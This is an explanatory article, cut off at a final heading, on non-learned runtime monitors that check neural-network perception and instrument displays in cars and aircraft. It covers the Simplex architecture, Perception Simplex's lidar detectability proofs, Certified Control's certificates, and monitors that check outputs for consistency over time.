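# Non-learned runtime monitors for learned perception and display systems in vehicles and aircraft

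## What a runtime monitor does and why its rule may be written by hand

A runtime monitor is a component that checks another component's output while the system is operating and raises an alarm when the output fails the check. The alarm starts a fallback, which may be a simpler function that takes over or a safe action such as braking. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists several other names for a monitor, including safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. It describes simplicity as one of a monitor's key characteristics, because the monitor itself has to be very reliable.

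Many vehicles now rely on neural networks to find obstacles and lanes in sensor data, and engineers are developing similar networks to find runways. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples during training. Engineers don't write down how it should tell a white truck from a bright sky, so they can't tell from reading the program where it will go wrong. Software also now draws the speedometer and warning lamps that used to be physical parts. A non-learned monitor checks such systems with a rule that an engineer has written by hand and that contains no trained parameters.

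### A truck on the road and a lamp on the dashboard

Early on 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan and a Tesla Model 3 drove into it, according to a Taiwan News report in the AI Incident Database. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes the car approaching in the fast lane while another vehicle slows and drives around the truck. The driver, who was uninjured, told responders that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and International Business Times reported that a preliminary police investigation found the same. The weather was clear, and video of the crash appears to show one attempt to brake just before impact. Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020) inferred from this that Autopilot had not detected the truck.

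That inference rests on video of the crash, but the pattern recurs in cases with better evidence. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed fatal collisions under autonomous control and found four with public investigation reports. In three, the system had failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually disregarded the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

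A camera or other sensor feeds the learned detector, which outputs a list of objects with their positions and sizes. A planner uses the list to choose a path, and the brakes and steering carry it out. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call this the sense-plan-act loop. A monitor would compare the detector's list with something else, such as distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner). If the lidar registers a solid object in the lane that is missing from the list, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback brakes the car.

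A monitor must raise the alarm quickly because, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, the car keeps moving between the error and the alarm. Their example is a detector that processes ten images a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2.8 metres between images, so if the monitor waits for ten bad results in a row, the car travels about 28 metres before braking begins.

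Ferreira and colleagues use an overturned truck as their example of a "semantic shift", in which an object belongs to a category in the training data but has an unusual relation to its surroundings. They write that a backup sensor cannot handle such a shift. This seems right if the backup sensor feeds another network trained only on upright trucks, but too strong for a check that detects whether something solid is in the lane, because that check does not have to recognise a truck.

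The display example comes from *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering*, by Bürkle, Oboril and Scholl of Intel (2024). Suppose a car's brake system fails and reports the failure correctly. Software must then draw the brake telltale (a warning or status symbol on the instrument display), blend it over whatever else is on the screen, and send the finished picture to the panel. A fault in that process can leave the symbol out, cut off half of it or make it nearly transparent. The driver then doesn't learn of the brake failure, even though the brake system reported it.

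Here the monitor sits between the finished picture and the panel. It reads the image from the video buffer, crops the small area where the telltale belongs and checks it. As a fallback, Bürkle and colleagues suggest a warning message and possibly a default icon in a replacement position on a plain, fixed background. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is enough to verify that simpler picture. A CRC is a short number computed from data, and it changes when the data are corrupted.

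The display monitor can check the display against the right answer, because the car already has the brake message and the stored icon. Cheng and colleagues stress that the car has no such record of whether an object on the road is really there, so a road monitor can detect a perception error only indirectly. It can compare the network's output with another sensor, with physical or geometric knowledge, or with earlier outputs, and engineers can write rules for all of these comparisons. It can also examine the network's internal computation, but this usually takes a learned monitor.

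### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for pairing a complex component with a simple one is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has a high-performance subsystem that nobody can fully verify, a high-assurance subsystem that does less but that engineers trust, and logic that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

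In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates this by imagining two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, while the other, bubble sort, is slow but has been proved correct. The fast program runs in isolation and may rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a verified routine goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list. The whole system is provably correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

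The example works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. The answer is correct if it has the same items in the right order. Control systems seldom allow such a complete check. It may be impossible to tell whether a given steering command is the correct one, so Sha uses a weaker test of whether the command would keep the system within the range of states in which it can remain stable. The switch rejects any command that might lead outside this range and allows the rest, including some poor ones.

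Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software developed for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. In Sha's pattern, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch, and the simple part must run on time and work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed.

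The switch in a Simplex controller evaluates speeds, positions and distances, so it can fail if a learned detector supplies them incorrectly. If the detector misses a truck, the switch checks safety as if the truck were not there and lets the vehicle drive on. Bansal and colleagues observe that earlier Simplex designs for vehicles covered control, planning and measurement uncertainty but not gross perception errors like this. Their Perception Simplex therefore applies the idea to perception, adding a separate safety layer that detects obstacles using an analyzable method.

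### Errors, tolerance and specification

A monitor can go wrong in two ways, and the remedy for one tends to aggravate the other.

| | Monitor accepts the output | Monitor raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is acceptable** | Correct acceptance: the system carries on | False alarm: the fallback starts without need |
| **Output contains a hazardous error** | Missed fault: the error reaches the brakes, the steering or the driver | Correct alarm: the fallback starts in time, if the monitor is fast enough |

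A missed fault reduces safety, while a false alarm reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes both effects into account in evaluating monitors. Judging a monitor requires both error rates, since one that rejects everything misses no faults but makes the system unusable. Rueß and Burton point out that false alarms can be dangerous too, because an emergency braking manoeuvre at the wrong moment might itself cause severe harm. They also add up quickly. A detector with ten outputs a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one acceptable output in 10,000, and brakes on each rejection, would brake the car unnecessarily three or four times an hour.

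Tolerance is the amount of deviation from a reference or rule that the monitor accepts. A brake telltale with one missing pixel is still recognizable, but a monitor with no tolerance would reject it. With too much tolerance, the monitor would accept a symbol that has half disappeared.

The tolerance is based on the specification, a written statement of which outputs are acceptable and when. Ferreira and colleagues show how engineers derive one for a factory robot that must not collide with a human. The engineers turn this requirement into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to any obstacle that its laser senses. In the simplest case, with speed v and constant deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a), and the monitor raises an alarm when the measured distance d falls to that value plus a margin.

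The same translation is harder for a car. Ferreira and colleagues argue that stopping for everything a laser senses would be too conservative, and that raw camera pixels support no usable rule. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid obstacles without telling one kind of obstacle from another. These positions are compatible, because the first concerns how often the car stops and the second concerns whether it hits anything, but they favor different specifications. Cheng and colleagues add that a formal specification is usually incomplete and may cover only some of the important aspects of safety.

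The effort this takes depends on the hazard. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) explains that development and verification must be most rigorous at ASIL D. Hazards rated QM carry no such requirement. In *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, the supplier Aptiv says that a speed indicator stuck at zero from the start of a journey could rate as QM, because the driver easily notices, while brake failure at high speed could rate as ASIL D.

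Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) also has rules for dividing a safety requirement among several elements and for analysing failures that depend on one another. With such a division, a rigorously developed monitor can meet much of a requirement that another component could not meet alone. However, the standard expressly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. It is therefore poorly suited to a network that runs exactly as its developers built it but still misses a truck.

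### Deterministic, non-learned and independent

People who ask for a "deterministic" monitor often want one with a hand-written rule, or one that will not fail together with the network. A monitor can have any one of these three properties without the others.

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Most trained networks meet this description. Training fixes the parameters, and the network is then a composition of functions, one for each layer, which Cheng and colleagues write as f = f^L ∘ … ∘ f^1. If the hardware carries out the arithmetic identically, the same image gives the same result every time. Bürkle and colleagues use this property to check their monitor, which is learned. While a telltale is off, the monitor processes a stored test image and compares the result with a stored reference, and any difference at pixel level indicates a fault in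 the monitor. Repeatability does not make a network correct, because it can miss the same truck every time. Bansal and colleagues use "deterministic" in a stronger sense when they promise "deterministic fault tolerance", meaning a guarantee that holds whenever stated conditions are met.

Whether a monitor is non-learned depends on where its decision rule came from. The braking rule above is non-learned because an engineer wrote it using a formula from physics. But the distance d may come from a neural network, and if the network misses the truck, there is no d to compare and the rule raises no alarm. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors often take the perception output for granted in this way. Anyone who describes a monitor as non-learned should therefore also state where its inputs come from.

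A monitor is independent of the component it checks, with respect to a given cause, if that cause does not make both fail. Two copies of one program on two computers are independent with respect to a broken chip but not a programming error. Bansal and colleagues therefore prefer redundancy between different methods, such as satellite positioning and inertial navigation. A hand-written lidar check is not independent of a detector that uses the same lidar, because both fail if the lidar is blinded, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A learned monitor with its own camera and training data might be more independent.

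### Learned monitors and the wish for a separate check

Much recent research concerns learned monitors. One family estimates the network's uncertainty. A classifier's final scores are a poor guide to uncertainty, although they look like probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of these as digits with a probability of 0.95 or more. Other methods try to get a better estimate by running the network repeatedly. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes one of these, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each run. If 10 runs out of 100 deviate from the rest, the estimated certainty is 90%.

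Other learned monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. Some use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. A badly rebuilt image suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. Ferreira and colleagues warn that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Activation-pattern monitors record which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off for each training example. They raise an alarm when a new image produces a pattern outside the stored set, or one that differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons. The comparison takes a few lines of ordinary code, but the monitor counts as learned because the stored set comes from training data and a trained network.

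An alarm from any of these can trigger a handover of control to a simpler system or a human operator, as *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes. It is less clear how well the alarms track real errors. Ferreira and colleagues find the experimental results too conflicting for firm conclusions, and report that several methods that did well in their original papers did poorly in a later comparison.

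One reason to write the monitor's rule by hand is that the network is hard to verify. Bansal and colleagues note that proving even simple properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, so the computing time of every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the problem in the worst case. The proofs that succeed cover small sets of inputs. Safety engineers also have less of what they used to rely on, which Rueß and Burton say included a human who can take over, testable behaviour and a complete specification. An emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than any human could. If the safety argument cannot rest on the network, it has to rest on something else, and a second network would need its own safety argument.

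Bürkle and colleagues advocate a learned monitor, but they acknowledge that one can prove mathematically that a CRC detects every single-pixel error, while evidence for their own monitor is harder to obtain. They still prefer the learned monitor because a CRC can hardly cope with symbols that the display blends over a changing background. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, chose an existing geometric lidar algorithm for their safety layer. It does less than a modern detector, but they chose it because they could work out in advance which obstacles it would find. Keeping the checker separate from the network also has practical advantages. Engineers can keep the same checker when they retrain the network, and a safety team that had no part in building the network can develop it.

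## Checking obstacle and lane detection against lidar geometry

Lidar directly measures the distance to solid surfaces, so engineers can interpret its readings with geometry instead of a trained network. Two research designs use lidar this way in a monitor. In Perception Simplex, the monitor runs its own simple obstacle detector and compares the results with the network's. In Certified Control, the driving software has to send the monitor evidence that each proposed action is safe, and the monitor does no detection of its own.

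### How Perception Simplex catches a missed obstacle

Perception Simplex divides a vehicle's software into a mission layer, which does all the driving, and a safety layer, which can override it. Bansal and colleagues used Apollo 5.0, an open-source self-driving system from Baidu, as the mission layer. The geometric algorithm in their safety layer is Depth Clustering, which has no trained parameters. Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer does the following:

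1. It takes each obstacle on its own list and looks for a mission-layer detection that covers it. If there is one, it moves on to the next obstacle.
2. If there is none, it works out whether a collision is possible, by checking whether the area that the obstacle could reach overlaps the car's planned path before the car could stop.
3. If a collision is possible, it brakes. Otherwise the mission layer stays in control.

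The comparison uses only the distance to the obstacle's nearest edge and the line on the road that the car must not cross, because a car can avoid an obstacle without recognising it. Overestimating the distance matters more than underestimating it, since an underestimate makes the car brake early, while an overestimate makes the calculation of stopping distance wrong. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues therefore allowed a detector to overestimate a distance by at most 10 cm plus 5%. They also required the detection to cover at least 75% of the line that the obstacle makes unsafe to cross.

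The safety layer only checks whether the network has detected the obstacles that the safety layer itself has found, so it doesn't catch obstacles the network reports that aren't there. It also doesn't evaluate how the mission layer responds to an obstacle both layers have found. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping into the road. If the network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects it, the safety layer releases the brake, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse collision and the safety layer can't tell whether it would.

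### Which obstacles the lidar algorithm is certain to find

The safety layer is useful only if engineers know which obstacles Depth Clustering will find. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives a "detectability model" to determine this from the sensor used and the obstacle's height and distance.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so it produces one column of points for each direction. Depth Clustering assumes that the lowest point in a column lies on the road. It then computes the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. The slope is 0° along a flat road and 90° up a vertical wall. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the paper), the algorithm marks that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

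Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. Let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the lower point on the obstacle. The slope changes by α at the lower point and by 90° − α at the upper one. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the algorithm always detects the obstacle if the algorithm's threshold is below 45°. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when α exceeds the threshold. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* proves that the algorithm can detect an upright obstacle on a flat road only in these two ways.

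If lidar beams are 0.4° apart, an upright obstacle 50 m away must be about 0.70 m tall to be certain of meeting the two-beam condition. At that distance, the beams are 50 × tan 0.4° ≈ 0.35 m apart. In the worst case, one beam hits the road just in front of the obstacle, and the next two meet the obstacle almost 0.35 m and almost 0.70 m above the road. At 25 m, a height of about 0.35 m is enough. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which adapts the model to air taxis, uses the same two-beam condition and describes the result as pessimistic, because a single beam is sometimes enough.

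Whether it is enough depends on where the beams fall. Consider a box 0.5 m tall, 50 m from a lidar mounted 2.18 m above the road. If two adjacent beams reach the box's position at heights of 0.20 m and 0.55 m, only the lower one hits it. The next beam down reaches the road about 3.2 m in front of the box, so α is only 3.6° and the algorithm mistakes the box for road. If the beams arrive 10 cm higher, α is about 15° and the algorithm finds the box. An overturned truck like the one in Taiwan is not a borderline case, because at least five beams would hit a surface two metres tall at 50 m.

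The 0.70 m figure assumes a solid, upright obstacle on a flat road and exact distance readings. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* extends the model to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, roads that change slope, and readings with a known maximum error. The algorithm cannot detect a surface that slopes less than the 10° threshold, whatever its size. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a column of beams to hit it. The lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars, has columns 0.136° apart, which is a little under 18 cm at 75 m, so a thin post might fall between them.

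The model does not represent other effects, but assumes conditions that somebody else must ensure. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything within 6.7 m of the main Waymo sensor. Every beam that hits a solid surface within range must also return strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Glass, very dark surfaces, rain, fog and dust can break this condition.

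Bansal and colleagues later offered a rule of thumb for bad weather. The strength of a beam falls with distance R as e^(−σR), where σ depends on the air, so the usable range is inversely proportional to σ. They give typical values for σ of 0.1 in clear air, 1 in haze and 10 in fog. By this rule, a range of 75 m in clear air shrinks to 7.5 m in haze. The model doesn't cover the nearest 6.7 m, so the guarantee would then apply to less than a metre of road. The rule is crude, but it suggests that the guarantee is useful essentially only in clear weather.

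### Tests on recorded traffic and in simulation

To test whether the algorithm does as well on real data, the researchers randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from the 202 in the Waymo validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, with each obstacle counted once for every scan it appeared in. Of these, 7,565 were outside the excluded zone around the car and posed a risk of collision. According to an automatic comparison, Depth Clustering detected 7,402 of them adequately, leaving 163 possible misses.

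The researchers then inspected these 163 by eye and concluded that 153 had faulty labels, which were either larger than the object or out of place. The other 10 were consecutive scans of a single vehicle, which the algorithm had split into more than one box. The researchers counted all 163 as detected, so the final number of misses was zero.

This is good evidence that the algorithm rarely overlooks ordinary traffic in good weather. It is weaker evidence about debris, since the labels cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and an "unknown" class. Successive scans of the same car are also not independent trials. The people who reclassified the 163 cases had also designed the test, and they counted only misses, so there is no false-alarm rate.

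Knowing how far away the algorithm is certain to see an obstacle gives a maximum safe speed. If the car's software takes L seconds to respond, the car travels a distance vL on top of the braking distance v²/(2a). Setting the sum equal to the available distance D and solving for v gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For their simulation, Bansal and colleagues assumed an obstacle 0.75 m tall (the back of a saloon car), a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.01 s. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 m. This is well short of the simulated lidar's 100 m range because its 32 beams were spread over about 41°, much further apart than in the example above. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would permit a higher speed.

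The 10 ms response time looks optimistic. The researchers measured up to 38 ms for obstacle detection in the safety layer and up to another 10 ms for the decision logic. Using the combined 48 ms lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s, but the measurements exclude time spent waiting for the next lidar scan.

In the simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane, starting 10 to 100 m away at 5 to 40 m/s. The researchers compared three set-ups: Apollo driving alone, a car that braked fully from the start, and Perception Simplex with the obstacle deleted from the network's output. They ran each combination ten times, for 2,400 runs in all.

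At speeds below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as the car that braked from the start, which is the best result braking can achieve. Braking can't prevent every collision, though. A car that starts at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop at the assumed deceleration, so it will hit an obstacle 10 m away whatever the monitor does. Above 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex had more collisions than the car that braked from the start, as the model predicts. Only three of the eight speeds tested were below the limit, so the evidence for the central claim is about 300 runs of a single scenario. These runs show that the parts work together as designed, but the claim that the system works for other stationary obstacles depends on the proof.

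### The conflict between verifiability, tolerance and sensitivity

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a monitor with its own simple perception will not be good enough. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- It should be **verifiable**, meaning small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It should be **tolerant**, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action would be unsafe.
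- It should be **sensitive**, meaning that it prevents accidents over a wide range of typical conditions. Making a collision less severe is not enough if the monitor could have averted it.

A tolerant monitor here is one that raises few false alarms, and a sensitive monitor is one that misses few faults. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, uses the words "honest" and "sound" for these properties.

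A monitor can easily be sensitive by rejecting every action, or tolerant by rejecting none. The researchers argue that being both takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. They point out that automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is useful but may brake too late. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system.

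Their main example is snow. Snowflakes reflect lidar beams, so a scan of an empty road in a snowstorm contains many points close to the car. A monitor could run an algorithm that recognises snow and removes it, but then somebody has to verify that algorithm. A simple monitor might instead brake when more than a certain share of the points are close. Suppose that snow accounts for 5% of the points and a motorcycle for 3%. A threshold above 5% misses the motorcycle, while a threshold below 5% stops the car for snow. (Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with thresholds of 10% and 90%, and say that the higher one would cause needless stops. That seems to be the wrong way round, since a monitor that waits for 90% of the points would hardly ever brake, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the figures.)

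The detectability model answers part of this objection by showing that a simple lidar detector can have a proven limit low enough to be useful. Jackson and colleagues say that a conflict between verifiability, tolerance and sensitivity seems inevitable, but they don't prove it. For stationary obstacles in clear weather, Perception Simplex comes close to combining verifiability and sensitivity.

It does so partly by leaving out hard cases such as snow, for which the model guarantees nothing. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, and Bansal and colleagues list the lack of a proof for these later steps as a limitation. If the filter discarded a real obstacle, the theorem would still be true of the earlier step, but the car would not brake. Much as with the snow filter, nobody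 has verified the step that makes the monitor tolerant. The theorem also applies to the algorithm's geometry and doesn't establish that the program implements it correctly.

Tolerance is the design's weakest point. The original study's only evidence for it was one comparison, in which the car started at 1 m/s with an obstacle in the next lane and the safety layer caused a little extra braking. Four years later, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) stated that the design can substantially reduce performance through excessive caution, even when the network makes no mistakes, and described it as treating its whole field of view as the car's own lane.

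The remedy has two parts. First, when the safety layer finds an action unsafe, it sends the planner the obstacle's location and requests a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. Second, the safety layer now takes lane boundaries from a neural network in the mission layer, though its own decision rule is still non-learned. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

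*Synergistic Simplex* allows the safety layer to use the output of a learned function if that function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives anything from it. Lane detection meets this condition, so the original guarantee still holds when only the obstacle detector fails. The risk rises if lane detection also fails. Suppose a lane fault leads to a dangerous plan with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. If both functions fail, the paper's formulas give a risk of 0.9 with no safety layer, 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.7 with Synergistic Simplex.

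Such double failures fall outside the guarantee of both designs, but it matters how often they happen. In the test system, one end-to-end network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The two outputs count as independent under the paper's definition because neither feeds the other, but a single unusual scene could plausibly corrupt both. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a car crossing the road.

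### Making the driving software supply the evidence

Certified Control deals with the conflict by moving the difficult work out of the monitor. Like Sha's sorting example, it relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The main driving software may use any method, including neural networks, to decide that an action is safe. It must then assemble a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The monitor checks the certificate against a fixed rule. If the check fails, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

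The driving software selects the readings. To prevent it from inventing them, each sensor in the full design adds a cryptographic signature to its data, which the monitor verifies. Jackson and colleagues found that signing and verifying 100 lidar points took 1.4 ms with a secret key shared between sensor and monitor, and about half a second with a common public-key method. They didn't include signatures in the lidar tests on their model car.

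The lidar certificate is for the action of driving straight on. It uses the fact that a reading from a distant point shows that nothing solid was in the way of the beam. If enough such beams pass through the space ahead, there is no room between them for a large obstacle. The monitor imagines a rectangle across the lane at the car's stopping distance and works out where each beam passes through it. It then checks that:

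- every point in the certificate is at least as far away as the stopping distance;
- the points reach both sides of the rectangle, as well as its top and bottom;
- neighbouring points in a row are no more than a set distance apart, the rows are no more than a set distance apart, and no point strays too far from the height of its row.

In snow, the driving software removes the lidar points it classifies as snowflakes. The monitor checks whether the remaining points are close enough together to show that the lane is clear of large objects, so it doesn't need to verify the classification. If the software mistakenly removes the points on a real obstacle, the gap they leave makes the check fail.

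Lidar beam spacing limits this method too, but less severely. With beams 0.4° apart, the rows are 0.35 m apart at 50 m, so no certificate can rule out an obstacle that fits between them. However, a wide enough obstacle leaves a hole by blocking only one row, whereas Depth Clustering needs two rows to guarantee detection. This method's limit is therefore nearer 0.35 m than 0.70 m.

A certificate also needs a reading for every part of the rectangle, and an open road may not provide one. If a lidar with a 75 m range is mounted 2.18 m above a flat, empty road, a beam that reaches the road at 75 m is only about 0.73 m above it at 50 m. Any higher beam hits nothing within range and produces no reading, so the certificate couldn't show that the upper part of the lane is clear. A detector such as Depth Clustering avoids this problem by treating a lack of obstacle points as a clear road, but this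 gives weaker evidence.

### What the proof covers

The lidar monitor is 32 lines of Python, which Jackson and colleagues verified by hand. They wrote down what must be true at each point in the code, including statements that stay true on every pass through a loop, and showed that each statement follows from the one before. This shows that the program accepts only certificates that satisfy the written rules.

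A separate argument connects the rules to what is on the road. If points along a line leave no gap larger than δ, including at its ends, any segment of the line longer than δ must contain at least one of them. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would therefore have blocked at least one beam, and the reading from that beam would be false. The researchers proved the statement about segments by hand, and Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical formulas, found none for up to 99 points.

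The paper seems to make a small error in going from one dimension to two. It says that a valid certificate rules out any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than the permitted row spacing plus the permitted deviation within a row. But the deviation should count twice, because points in the upper row may be too high while those in the lower row are too low. For example, if the rows are at heights of 20 and 40 cm and the permitted deviation is 5 cm, the paper's formula rules out any obstacle taller than 25 cm. But if the points are in fact at 15 and 45 cm, a 28 cm object extending from 16 to 44 cm fits between them. The error is easy to correct. Z3 could not have found it because the researchers gave it only the one-dimensional statement, so even a short proof like this one needs checking against the physical claim it supports.

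The software that produces the certificate has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many as the monitor. All but 98 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio depends on what the researchers chose to count. The monitor is probably still far simpler, because the ratio would be much larger for a driving system with neural networks. The verified program also differs slightly from the one that ran on the car. The earlier version sorted the points itself, but the researchers later moved the sorting to the driving software to make the proof easier.

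### Tests with a model car and recorded driving

Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale car, dropping confetti in front of it to imitate snow. With suitable settings, the driving software removed the confetti points and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then altered the software to remove thin obstacles too, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The remaining points had gaps, so the monitor rejected the certificate and stopped the car.

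These tests show tolerance and sensitivity, each in only one situation. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or the error rates, and indoor confetti is much easier to handle than a snowstorm at highway speed. In a complete white-out, too few lidar points would remain however good the snow filter was, so the monitor would stop the car.

The researchers also designed a certificate for lane detection. It contains the camera image, a curve for each lane boundary as seen from above, and the information needed to convert between this view and the camera's. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and about the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) for a US freeway lane. To check that the curves match something in the image, it then picks out edges and bright areas, lays each curve over the result and measures how well they agree. The best match must lie on the proposed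 curve and exceed a fixed threshold.

They ran this check on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane detector is a neural network. The recordings included a rainy night and roads other than highways. The monitor caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected some frames because other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5 m. The researchers acknowledge that this is too slow for a production car. On the model car, they used coloured tape to make a simple lane finder report false lanes, and the monitor rejected all of them.

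A line in an image may pass both checks without being on the road. Jackson and colleagues mention a video in which a Tesla on Autopilot almost hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software mistook a reflection along the barrier for a lane line. Their check on the shape of the lane rejected that image, but a different reflection might have passed. They therefore added lidar points along each proposed line, and the monitor checks that these points lie on the ground. In a test, they stuck one line of tape to the floor and the other to a raised platform so that the two looked like a normal lane to the camera, and the monitor correctly rejected them.

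The lane checks depend more on the driving software than the lidar check does. The software calculates where the ground is, and safety depends on that calculation because the certificate doesn't prove it correct. The software can also choose the brightness thresholds that the monitor uses to find lines in the image. The researchers haven't formally verified either lane monitor, and they consider the camera certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one because lane markings, unlike solid obstacles, are a social convention.

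### What a valid certificate does not prove

A valid lidar certificate proves that, when the sensor took its readings, a certain rectangle contained no object larger than a certain size in both width and height. A tall, thin pole or a long, low bar can still fit between the points. The certificate also doesn't show that the rectangle was in the right place. If the driving software has misjudged where the lane is, it can submit valid evidence that the wrong piece of road is clear. The certificate includes the permitted gaps and the stopping distance, so the monitor would need its own fixed limits and a trustworthy speed measurement. Otherwise, faulty software could pass the check by allowing larger gaps or a shorter distance.

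The proof also does not cover movement. The monitor checks each certificate without comparing it with the previous one, so it can accept a lane as clear when a cyclist is about to enter it from the side. The monitor assumes that the sensor data is correct, so a lidar that reports false distances would produce valid certificates for a blocked road.

An invalid certificate proves even less, because the road may be blocked or the driving software may have failed to collect good evidence for a safe action. In the second case, the monitor stops the car because of a programming error. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is more of a problem when stopping is itself dangerous. The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a rock if both leave the same hole in the lidar points. Finally, the approach assumes that the driving software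 can justify its decisions with sensor readings. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do this.

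## Checking whether perception outputs agree with each other and over time

Perception Simplex and Certified Control use lidar geometry to determine what is on the road. Another kind of monitor only compares outputs that the perception system already produces. If a camera network reports a truck in one frame and an empty lane in the next, a tenth of a second later, one of the reports is almost certainly wrong. A program can detect this contradiction without any record of whether the truck is there.

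### Rules about motion and overlapping views

Perception software usually includes a tracker, which gives each detected object an identity number and tries to keep it the same across frames. Engineers can then write rules about how a single object may change over time. For example, a truck should not turn into a bicycle, vanish from the middle of the picture, or move farther between two frames than a truck can travel in that time.

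Similar rules apply to the car's estimate of its own position. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, assume that their simulated car never exceeds 90 km/h. At that speed it covers 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, so if two position estimates a tenth of a second apart differ by more than 2.5 m, at least one is wrong. They also compare the change in estimated velocity with the acceleration that the car's motion sensor measured, and allow a difference of 0.5 m/s.

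A monitor can check two sensors that cover the same area by comparing their outputs at a single moment. PerSyS, built by Antonante and colleagues, compares two obstacle lists. The comparison fails if either list contains an object that has no match in the other, provided that the object is within the other sensor's field of view. Without the field-of-view condition, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the lidar detected a car beside the vehicle that a forward-facing camera could not see.

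### A rule written in temporal logic

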